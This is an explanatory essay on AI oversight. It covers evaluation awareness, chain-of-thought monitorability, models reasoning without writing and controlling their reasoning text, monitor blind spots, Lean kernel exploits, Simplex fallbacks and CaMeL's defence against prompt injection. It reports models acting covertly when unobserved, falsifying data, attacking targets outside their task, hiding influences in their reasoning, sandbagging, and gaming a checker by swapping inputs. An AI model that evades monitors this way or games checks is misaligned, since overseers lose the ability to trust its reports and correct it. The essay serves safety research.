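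Somebody also has to know what to compare. When a reply could leak data in either the requested field or an incidental remark, monitors that compared only the field caught 99.7% of leaks there but only 1.4% of those in the remark. Monitors that looked for any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks in the remark, but also blocked 75.7% of clean replies. Choosing the right comparison requires understanding how the system might fail, and a more inventive system could fail in ways that nobody thought to check for. A filter that works from a list has the same weakness.

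### Several reviewers with the same blind spot

People often respond to unreliable reviewers by adding more of them. Manheim and Homewood point out that further review can make up for occasional mistakes, but not for reviewers who don't understand the type of failure involved.

Like the layers of a defence in depth, reviewers multiply their protection only if their misses are independent. Suppose that each reviewer misses 10% of errors, and that half of those misses come from a shared blind spot, a set containing 5% of all errors that none of them can see. The share that gets past everyone is:

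s + (1 − s)mⁿ

Here s is the size of the shared blind spot, n is the number of reviewers, and m is the chance that a reviewer misses an error outside the blind spot. If s is 5% and each reviewer misses 10% of errors overall, m is about 5.3%.

| Reviewers | Errors missed if reviewers are independent | Errors missed with a 5% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
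| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% |

At least 5% of errors get through no matter how many reviewers of this kind a developer adds. With three reviewers, that is 50 times as many as we would expect if they made mistakes independently. A weaker reviewer who makes different mistakes would help more than another of the same kind. If the third reviewer missed half of all errors, but independently of the other two, the team would miss about 2.6%. Ariane 5's backup unit lacked this advantage because it was identical to the main unit.

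Anthropic's permission experiment provides real data for checking whether the testers' misses were independent of the classifier's. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the misses had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116, but Anthropic reports that they caught only 6. Together, the two reviewers would therefore have missed 110 commands, barely fewer than the classifier alone.

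Agreement between reviewers can hide a shared mistake. Xu asked two language models to check an early version of the benchmark, and both approved all 40 scenarios. A simple statistical test then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance without understanding the task. Correcting this overturned three of the study's findings.

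Shared errors could become more common as models improve. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues measured how often pairs of models made the same mistakes, beyond the overlap expected from their accuracy alone. The mistakes were more alike among more capable models. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The study relied heavily on multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show how large the shared blind spot would be when one agent reviews another's code or research.

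Developers can estimate a blind spot by planting known errors and counting how many every reviewer misses, as Anthropic's experiment in effect did. Comparing the reviewers' ordinary reports is not enough, because an error they all miss appears in none of the reports. However, planted errors test only for mistakes that somebody has already thought of.

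## Watching AI systems through tests and written reasoning

Overseers of AI can judge only the evidence they have, and much of it comes from two sources. They test how a model behaves before release, and they read the reasoning it writes as it works. When they rely on tests, they assume that the model acts the same way in a test as in real use. When they rely on written reasoning, they assume that the model must write out its reasoning to do hard tasks and does not shape the text to suit a reader.

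Both assumptions affect a model's monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. It is partly a by-product of how developers currently build models, so it can decrease when they build them differently, even if the monitors stay the same.

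### Tests that a model can recognise

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test. It distorts the results if the model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. Suppose a model would misbehave in 2% of real tasks, but it recognises half of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would measure a rate of 1%, and if they knew how many tests the model recognised, they could double the result. This correction fails if the model is better at recognising tests that offer an opportunity for serious harm. If it recognised 95% of those, it would appear to misbehave in only 0.1% of them.

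Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) distinguishes verbalised awareness, in which the model writes that it may be in a test, from unverbalised awareness, which doesn't appear in its reasoning text. In a 2025 project with OpenAI, researchers at Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. The rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed remarks about tests, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted them. Cutting out part of a model's reasoning could change its behaviour for other reasons too, but the two edits moved the rate in opposite directions, as expected if the model acts covertly less often when it thinks it is being tested.

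Unverbalised awareness is harder to measure. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found rates of 6.5% for unverbalised awareness and 0.8% for verbalised awareness. Anyone who read only the reasoning text would have missed most of the awareness. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to awareness in this model and in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Apollo Research cites these results to argue that outside testers need access to a model's internal workings. Apollo is an outside tester and would benefit from that access, but Anthropic made the measurements.

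OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the safety document for that model, gives newer figures. OpenAI had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, redo the last part of 54,218 coding tasks taken from its own employees' past work. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission.

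Verbalised awareness can explain only a little of that improvement. If Astra had behaved perfectly in the 9.6% of tasks where it showed awareness, and exactly like Sol in the rest, it would have received about 66 flags. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Neither calculation covers unverbalised awareness.

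Apollo's own tests of Astra were apparently easier to recognise as tests. At the same reasoning setting, Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because awareness was so common and the testing had lasted only three days.

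Evaluation awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's simulated security exercises, which OpenAI describes in the same document, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly. Astra often wrote that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly judged the targets to be fake, the exercise is weak evidence of what it would do to real ones. But in earlier incidents, other models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their instructions, so a model that attacks only targets it believes are fake may still attack real ones.

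Developers therefore try not to depend on tests alone. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits designed to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring real work avoids the need to make a test realistic, but it requires evidence that a monitor can interpret. Since 2025, much of that evidence has come from the model's written reasoning.

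### Why models write their reasoning down

Nearly all leading language models use a design called the transformer, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose a token, the model passes information upwards through a fixed stack of layers. A result computed near the top can return to the bottom only if the model writes it down, since each written token becomes part of the input for the next. A long chain of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through the text at some point.

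In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explained why this was useful for safety. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and AISI. They gave two reasons why a model's reasoning might appear in its text:

- **Necessity:** the model cannot do the task without writing out its reasoning.
- **Propensity:** the model could do without, but tends to write its reasoning out anyway.

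Monitoring that relies on propensity can still catch a lot. Models that cheated or followed malicious instructions often wrote remarks such as "Let's hack" first. But this habit can change with training, or when a model learns that someone is reading its reasoning. Necessity gives a stronger guarantee, which can be expressed as a margin, R − U, where R is the amount of reasoning a harmful task requires and U is the amount a model can do without writing. If sabotage takes as much reasoning as a 30-minute problem and the model can do only 5 minutes' worth without writing, it has to write out most of the planning. As U grows, the margin shrinks, even if the monitor and the task stay the same.

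Even a large margin only guarantees that some of the reasoning is in the text. Korbak and colleagues noted that the incriminating part might still be missing, that people might not understand what the model wrote, and that some dangerous actions need little reasoning. They called monitorability fragile and described four ways in which it could decline:

- Developers could greatly expand reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, which gives a model no reason to keep its reasoning in clear English.
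- They could train the reasoning text directly, for example by rewarding a model for reasoning that looks harmless.
- They could train final answers to look good and unintentionally affect the reasoning as well, because the same parameters produce both.
- They could adopt new designs that let a model reason at length without writing.

OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally trained some models' reasoning directly, by grading it during reinforcement learning. It investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

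### The first measurements were reassuring

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability and publish the results. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) introduced 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each evaluation, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first did. In some, the task includes a hint, and the monitor judges whether the hint changed the model's answer. In others, the problem has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor identifies which steps the model took. In a third group, the monitor predicts something that researchers can check, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

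*Monitoring monitorability*, the paper behind the suite, scores a monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = share of true cases detected × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that detects 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything detects all the cheating but scores 0, because it clears none of the honest work.

Monitors generally did better when the model reasoned for longer. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning were much more effective than those that saw only actions and final answers. However, monitorability was very low in a test of whether a monitor could spot reasoning aimed at pleasing the user.

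OpenAI then tested whether monitorability declined as models grew. It changed little over two large reinforcement learning runs and rose in their early stages, although OpenAI warned that two runs could not rule out a decline at a much larger scale. Model size mattered more. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match the ability of a larger model that reasoned little, while being easier to monitor. The smaller model needed more computing to do this, which OpenAI called a "monitorability tax".

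The December suite measured how much a model's reasoning revealed when the model had no particular reason to hide anything. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* examined whether models could control their reasoning text on request. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines an ordinary question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. The 13 models tested followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

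On this evidence, OpenAI judged that such control was "unlikely to currently pose a major risk". The trends also looked favourable. Although larger models had somewhat more control, control fell when models reasoned for longer, and reinforcement learning reduced it more than tenfold in one small open model. Developers were expanding both reasoning length and reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not extrapolate from these trends to predict that control would stay low. It said it did not know why control was low or whether this would last, and it promised to report the measurement for future models as an early warning.

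### AISI's May report and the arrival of Astra

AISI was more pessimistic two months later. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. They concluded that current oversight relies on "contingent properties" of AI systems, many of which are likely to erode unless developers intervene. The experts disagreed about some of the most important ways this could happen, including whether systems that reason without text will become standard.

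The report also warned that future systems might store their memories in formats people can't read, or keep learning while in use, so that a model tested before release would be slightly different a month later. Taylor and colleagues recommended that developers track such changes and invest early in other forms of oversight. Lead author Jordan Taylor did not think oversight was failing at the time, and wrote in a personal comment that AI systems which deliberately do bad things "can usually be caught".

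GPT-6 Astra followed in September. The early-warning measurement OpenAI had introduced in March rose sharply, and so did AISI's measurement of how well models reason without writing their steps down.

| Measurement | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions about reasoning text followed, OpenAI's test | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Instructions about reasoning text followed, AISI's test | Not given | 48% | 93% |
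| Difficulty of mathematics solved without writing, AISI's test | Not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

OpenAI's figures compare reasoning texts of similar length, 750 to 1,250 tokens, because long texts are harder to control. AISI's test used different instructions, so its percentages are not comparable with OpenAI's, but both tests show a large increase from Sol to Astra.

Ordinary monitorability also fell. On the suite from December 2025, OpenAI found that monitors reading only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol at most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote at length, but remained in some cases. In one set of health questions, the patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that sounded independent of that opinion.

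AISI also found that Astra wrote in a more compressed style than earlier models. People could generally follow it, although unclear phrases were more common. Monitoring was harder for outsiders because OpenAI's customers receive summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text. In AISI's long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning, which was partly a surprise because reinforcement learning had reduced control in the model OpenAI examined in March. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning text, and quite confident that changes in Astra's design were not responsible. It had found only that control rose together with the ability to work without writing.

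### Measuring reasoning without writing

AISI measures unwritten reasoning with mathematics competition problems, each rated by the estimated time a strong competition student would need to solve it. The model must answer immediately, without written working. Its success rate falls as the ratings rise, and its time horizon is the rating at which a curve fitted to the results passes 50%. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the problems, and the model takes far less time than that to answer.

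The September figures were 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol. In December, AISI reported that Astra could solve problems rated at about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 for the best earlier model, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. On the September figures, there would have been a comfortable safety margin for a harmful task as demanding as a 20-minute problem before Astra, and none afterwards. This assumes that skill at competition mathematics carries over to planning something harmful, which nobody has shown.

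AISI warned that contamination may have inflated the September estimate. A test is contaminated if its problems or solutions were in the model's training data. The model may then remember an answer instead of working it out. Competition problems are easy to find online, and a model that remembers more of its training data would appear to reason better.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* provides a partial check. Its researchers ran Astra on 37 sets of tasks, including logic, programming and puzzles as well as mathematics. Astra did so well that the tests could not locate its limit, scoring at least 98% on 10 sets. The estimate therefore depended heavily on how the researchers treated the missing difficult tasks:

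| Method, using the short-answer tasks | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Fit a curve to the results as they are | 150 minutes |
| Add ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks and assume Astra fails them all | 19 minutes |
| Leave out the sets on which Astra's results barely varied | 9 minutes |

The researchers settled on a range of 8 minutes to an hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. One reader objected that this estimate depended mostly on the imaginary tasks. The researchers replied that Astra already failed at many shorter puzzles, so it would be strange if it succeeded at tasks lasting days.

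The result makes it unlikely that contamination explains the whole increase. Astra also improved on tasks where a remembered answer would probably help less, such as following a chain of look-ups, where it scored 100% compared with GPT-5.5's 63%. But on some number puzzles, Astra's horizon was still under a minute. With the imaginary sets included, its horizon for an 80% success rate was only about a minute and a half, and a model that had to complete every step of a plan without writing anything down would probably need that higher reliability.

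The same research project had used data up to April 2026 to forecast the 50% horizon. Its median prediction was that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and it expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra probably reached that level within months.

### Perplexity, architecture and training

In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* looked for the causes. It separately studied how well a model reasons without writing and how well it controls what it does write.

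As models' perplexity fell, they became better at reasoning without writing out the steps. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity in the first stage of training, before they teach a model to reason at length. A plausible explanation for the link is that most writing leaves out the reasoning behind its statements, so a model has to do some of that reasoning internally to predict the text well. OpenAI has also suggested perplexity as a basis for limits on AI.

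draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence from several sources and also found a strong correlation between low perplexity and unwritten reasoning. Correlation leaves some doubt about the cause, since models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer. If the link is causal, however, developers can't avoid the problem just by being careful with the reasoning text, because unwritten reasoning will improve whenever they make the underlying model better.

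Some changes to a model's architecture, the way its layers are connected, had a similar effect. One possible change is a looped transformer, which sends information through the same layers several times before writing a token. draganover cites a press report that Astra is built this way. A model with 100 layers can do very roughly 100 steps in a row before writing a token, and looping through them four times would allow 400. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a measure of this, called opaque serial depth. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns it into a more specific measure that companies could publish without waiting for behavioural tests. The measure would show how much unwritten reasoning a design permits, but a model may not learn to use all of it.

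OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could both increase a model's control over its reasoning text. The reinforcement learning result fits what happened with Astra but not with the small open model from March, so the effect seems to depend on the details of the training. OpenAI called its two measurements imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but it concluded that reasoning text would become harder to monitor as models grew more intelligent, a clear change from its reassuring results a year earlier.

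### The case that monitoring still works

On 2 December, AISI published its own follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). It reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". When OpenAI and AISI instructed recent models to evade monitoring, they succeeded more often than earlier models. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect a model that covertly underperformed in tests.

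These results show what models can do when told to, but it is much less clear how often they would do it unprompted. According to 凤凰网, AISI's findings on control cover only tests with explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures on how common such behaviour is in real use. Recent models also had trouble keeping control when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The hardest tasks need the most reasoning, so a monitor still has the best chance of reading something informative on those tasks.

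OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. It asked the model to secretly solve mathematics problems during a programming task, choosing problems too hard for Astra to solve without writing. A monitor that could see all of Astra's writing and actions always noticed. The necessity that Korbak and colleagues described seems to hold for tasks hard enough to require written reasoning.

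The case for monitoring is strongest for monitors that check actions as well as reasoning, because an action such as deleting a database is incriminating whatever the model wrote beforehand. In most of OpenAI's sabotage tests, monitors with access to both caught all or nearly all attempts. OpenAI uses these monitors on all of Astra's work that involves tools, both inside the company and for customers. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise describes AI monitors that review both actions and reasoning as typical, alongside conventional security monitoring.

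Actions are not a complete substitute for written reasoning. Poor research looks much the same whether the model made an honest mistake or held back on purpose, so a monitor that sees only the result may be unable to tell which happened. Xu's monitors had the same difficulty with leaks that left no sign in a reply. On the ordinary suite, monitors that saw only actions scored higher with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often mentioned the hints it had used. But monitors that saw everything generally scored lower with Astra, so its clearer actions did not make up for its less informative reasoning.

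Opinions differ on how dangerous the remaining gap is. In the discussion of *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, one reader thought that even an hour's worth of unwritten reasoning would not be enough to plan a way past competent monitors. Another pointed out that a model could use many short stretches of unwritten reasoning over a long task, though it is uncertain how much it could carry from one stretch to the next without writing something down. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on the system card, praises OpenAI's openness but argues that the company seems to be playing down how much monitorability has already been lost.

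OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives two main reasons for releasing Astra despite the decline: the model is better aligned than Sol, and the worrying results come largely from tests in which it was told to evade monitoring. The evidence for the first reason comes mostly from behavioural tests, and Astra recognises such tests more often than its predecessor did. Researchers usually detect that recognition by reading the model's reasoning. If the reasoning becomes less informative, they will find it harder to tell which test results to trust, so behavioural tests and written reasoning are less independent as safety layers than they look.

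Examining a model's internal activity could provide evidence that does not depend on how it behaves in tests or what it writes. In May, Taylor and colleagues considered this a promising fallback, but judged that only simple methods, such as probes, were starting to be ready for everyday use. OpenAI is exploring similar monitoring, as well as training models to confess to misbehaviour. In Astra's system card, the company said it would not let monitorability decline past a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it did not specify the limit.

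## Simple safety layers that have held

The cases so far come mostly from accident inquiries, broken ciphers and successful attacks, so they overstate how often safety layers fail. Successes are rarely investigated. The success of the Therac-20's hardware circuits was recorded only because a physicist wondered about the blown fuses.

Suppose that 1,000 safety layers guard systems that grow more capable, and 50 of the layers fail. Someone who studies only accident reports sees those 50 and none of the 950 that held. The reports can also make human review look dangerous when it makes no difference to the failure rate. If 800 of the 1,000 layers relied on a human reviewer and 40 of those failed, the failure rate is 5% with or without a reviewer, but 40 of the 50 failures in the reports were in layers that had one.

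A safety layer may have held only because nothing tested it, so the most useful cases to study are those where the demands on a layer grew enormously and it still met them. The best recent example comes from mathematics.

### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Its safety layer is the kernel, a small program that checks every step of a proof to keep people from accepting a false theorem. The design follows an approach that the computer scientist Robin Milner pioneered. *Computational Logic* (Paulson, 2017) explains that this approach lets users write their own code to construct proofs without compromising correctness.

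Lean treats a statement as a type, meaning a description of what kind of object is allowed, and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. To check one step:

1. The prover, which may be a person or a program, submits a function f and an object p, and proposes f(p) as a proof of Q.
2. The kernel works out the types of f and p from their parts, all the way down to definitions and axioms.
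3. If f turns proofs of P into proofs of Q, and p is a proof of P, the kernel accepts f(p). If p proves some other statement, the kernel rejects it.

A long proof consists of many such steps. The kernel checks each one the same way, whether it came from a brilliant idea or a lucky guess. Even if a proof took decades to find, checking it only requires going through the steps one by one.

### AI proofs in 2026

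In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about eleven days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains no unproved placeholders.

A bigger test came on 6 October, when OpenAI published results from an internal model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says an average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that the conjecture concerns a problem in which many constraints must be satisfied at once. Roughly, it states that even a poor approximate solution can be extremely hard to find.

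The proof had a Lean certificate before almost anyone understood it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. She could not read the paper without an AI's help and called its central construction "alien craziness". Human reviewers could not keep up with the prover, but the Lean kernel could still check the proof.

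Results without a Lean version did not have this protection. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the collection, repeats OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. A kernel rejects a derivation that depends on a wrong sign, even if the surrounding text is convincing.

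### Bugs in the kernel

The prover's capability is irrelevant only if the kernel has no bugs. If the kernel has a bug, a prover that searches hard enough may find it and "prove" a false statement.

This happened twice in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to release notes from Lean (2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks already worked. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

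The next bug was more serious, because comparator did not stop it. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length from an account of the incident by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. When the kernel processed certain nested definitions, it dropped some of their parameters without checking them, and the disproof hid an invalid expression in those parameters. Lean's ordinary interface would have caught the expression, but the disproof sent it directly to the kernel. Lean's developers received a report on 28 July and had a fix ready an hour later.

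The disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. Nanoda did inspect the expression that the kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug made it accept that expression. Its developer had already fixed this bug, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design. So a second checker helps if its developers write it independently and users keep it current.

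Kumar thought it was a coincidence that the two bugs were found so close together, but he couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report on nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models had become good enough to find such bugs. If he is right, proof checkers face growing pressure too. They are in a better position than most safety layers, because a kernel is small enough to examine closely and each repair fixes a bug for everyone who updates. Lean's developers have promised more testing and more independent checkers.

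The code around the kernel is much larger. In September, the security company Trail of Bits found a flaw in a Lean function for cutting up text, again with GPT-5.6, and used it to produce a very short, invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as checked. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) stresses that the kernel was not at fault.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

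A kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtraction of whole numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can write a statement that looks like a hard problem but has a trivial proof, which a stronger prover is more likely to find.

Even specialists often make such mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers wrote and reviewed formal versions of 50 theorems from a leading journal, then had AI models audit them. The audit found mistakes in 11 of the 50. It also found 7 others where the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. As of October, the maintainers of a collection of 3,604 statements had made 511 corrections of this kind.

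AI review doesn't catch everything. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project on the theory of machine learning, describes three false statements that survived several rounds of checking by an AI. The AI kept failing to prove them and proposed increasingly drastic rewrites of the proof, until a human found counterexamples. A statement that was true but not what was intended would be harder to notice, because the proof would succeed.

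*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) adds that Lean files can compile even when the main theorem depends on an unproved placeholder or is weaker than the theorem in the paper. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard's criteria for trusting a proof, summarised in *ProofVMM* (2026), therefore include both a match with a trusted statement of the theorem and approval by an independent kernel.

Lean still makes the reviewer's job much smaller. As SiliconANGLE (2026) noted of some earlier OpenAI results, a mathematician has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem. The mathematician must read the statement and its definitions, which can take expertise, but doesn't have to read the proof. The work now grows with the number of theorems rather than the difficulty of the proofs.

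### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers can sometimes guarantee that an aircraft or a factory robot has a way back to safety, even though they can't prove in advance that its every action will be right. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, developed this idea as the Simplex architecture, after working with colleagues on a related design described in Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. In Simplex, a complex controller with good performance normally runs the system. A simple, thoroughly verified controller stands by, and switching logic gives it control when the complex one brings the system too close to danger. Crenshaw (2008) described Simplex as keeping the safety of the simple part while gaining the features of the complex one.

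Aviation has a similar division of labour. In one flight-control system, an autopilot that meets the highest software safety standard takes steering commands from a guidance program that is too complex to meet it.

An obvious alternative is to build several complex controllers and let them vote. According to Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper of that name, Sha found that splitting a budget between different versions can make a system either more or less reliable. What matters more is a simple, reliable core. A small calculation shows why. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, another set of slides based on Sha's work, gives the usual formula for the chance that a component works throughout a mission of length t, where λ is its failure rate:

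R(t) = e^(−λt)

Suppose that λ is proportional to a program's complexity and inversely proportional to the effort spent on it. Suppose also that a complex controller has λt = 0.1 when it receives all the available effort, and that a simple controller is a tenth as complex.

| Design | Chance of a safe mission |
|---|---|
| One complex controller with the whole budget | 90.5% |
| Three complex controllers that vote, with a third of the budget each | 83.3% |
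| A simple fallback with a third of the budget, behind a complex controller with the rest | At least 97.0% |

The last figure assumes that the switching logic always works and switches in time.

To switch in time, the logic needs the set of states from which the simple controller can still recover. At each check, it should let the complex controller continue only if nothing that controller could do before the next check would take the system out of this set. This test covers the worst the complex controller could do, so it doesn't require predicting or understanding that controller.

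For a driverless truck heading for a wall at its top speed v, the simple controller might just brake. If the brakes slow the truck by 5 metres per second every second, and 0.2 seconds can pass before they take hold, the truck must switch while its distance from the wall is still at least:

0.2v + v²/10

The truck needs 12 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and 44 metres to stop from 20. If the owner fits a motor that takes it to 20 metres per second and leaves the switch set at 12 metres, the truck will still be going at nearly 18 metres per second when it hits the wall. If the owner only installs cleverer driving software, 12 metres remains enough. Simplex can therefore keep working however intelligent the complex controller becomes, but the switching point must be recalculated if the machine becomes physically more powerful. Simplex also needs a recoverable state to return to, which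 Stein's unstable aircraft had only for disturbances up to a certain size.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

AI agents read emails, web pages and documents that strangers have written. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in one of these texts, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Training an agent to ignore such instructions works only if attackers can't find new ways to fool it.

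CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this contest. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't use tools and can only return pieces of data, such as a date or an account number. Conventional software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against security rules.

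If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice, an instruction hidden in the invoice to forward the user's emails has no effect, however persuasive its wording, because the model that wrote the plan never reads it. But the invoice could still contain a false account number. Only a rule such as "pay only known suppliers" would stop that payment, and somebody has to write such rules. The design also makes an agent less useful for tasks it can't plan before reading, such as "do whatever this email asks".

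### An experiment on forged certificates

Vyas and Stoev (2026), in *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models*, tested a similar separation. A language model proposed designs, such as electrical filters and strands of DNA, in five fields of science and engineering, and an ordinary program containing the relevant equations decided whether to certify them. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced valid designs for 26 of 50 achievable goals without the program and obtained certificates for 44 with it.

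Some of the model's goals were impossible. In one, it had to verify that two stars with masses of 36 and 29 suns have a chirp mass, which governs the gravitational waves they emit, of 50 suns. The true value is 28.1. When the model could supply the masses itself, it often substituted another pair that gave 50, and the checker certified a correct calculation about the wrong stars. This happened in 10 of 15 trials under one common setting.

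Vyas and Stoev then fixed the masses where the model could not change them and had the checker calculate the chirp mass itself. They observed no false certificates in 80 trials of this design across all five fields, even after putting a bug back into the checker.

The 80 trials are weaker evidence than they seem. In 50 of them, two models each attempted the full set of 25 impossible goals, and on that set even the easily fooled checker had issued only three false certificates. Vyas and Stoev acknowledge that the guarantee comes from the design and the trials only test the implementation.

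They also argue that a model's capability affects how often the system gives an answer, but not whether its certificates are true. To test this, they gave the impossible goals to a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. It produced no false certificates, but it also reached no verdict in any of its 25 trials. They ran it only with the easily fooled checker, so the result isn't evidence about the safer design. The other two models were also far weaker than today's best, and neither was trying to find bugs in the checker's code, as the AI behind the Collatz disproof apparently did. A certificate also covers only the equations in the program, so a drug formulation can satisfy them and still fail in a laboratory because of forces they leave out.

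### What the surviving layers have in common

Lean, Simplex, CaMeL and the physics checker differ in most respects, but each depends on the same three conditions.

**Every action passes through the layer.** A theorem counts as proved in Lean only if the kernel has accepted it. Trail of Bits' false proof exploited code outside the kernel. The New York Stock Exchange's slowdowns did not meet this condition in the Flash Crash, because orders could go elsewhere. An AI agent could likewise get around CaMeL if it had a second, unguarded internet connection.

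**Checking is easier than doing.** Calculating a truck's stopping distance is much easier than driving the truck through traffic, so a safety layer that checks this distance can stay simple while the driving system becomes more capable. A person reviewing an agent's code usually lacks this advantage, because understanding a large program can take as long as writing it.

**The rule captures the harm.** Once the statement is right, a valid proof is what a mathematician wants from Lean. The truck's rule captures only part of the harm, because it prevents collisions with the wall but not injuries to a pedestrian who steps out in front of the truck.

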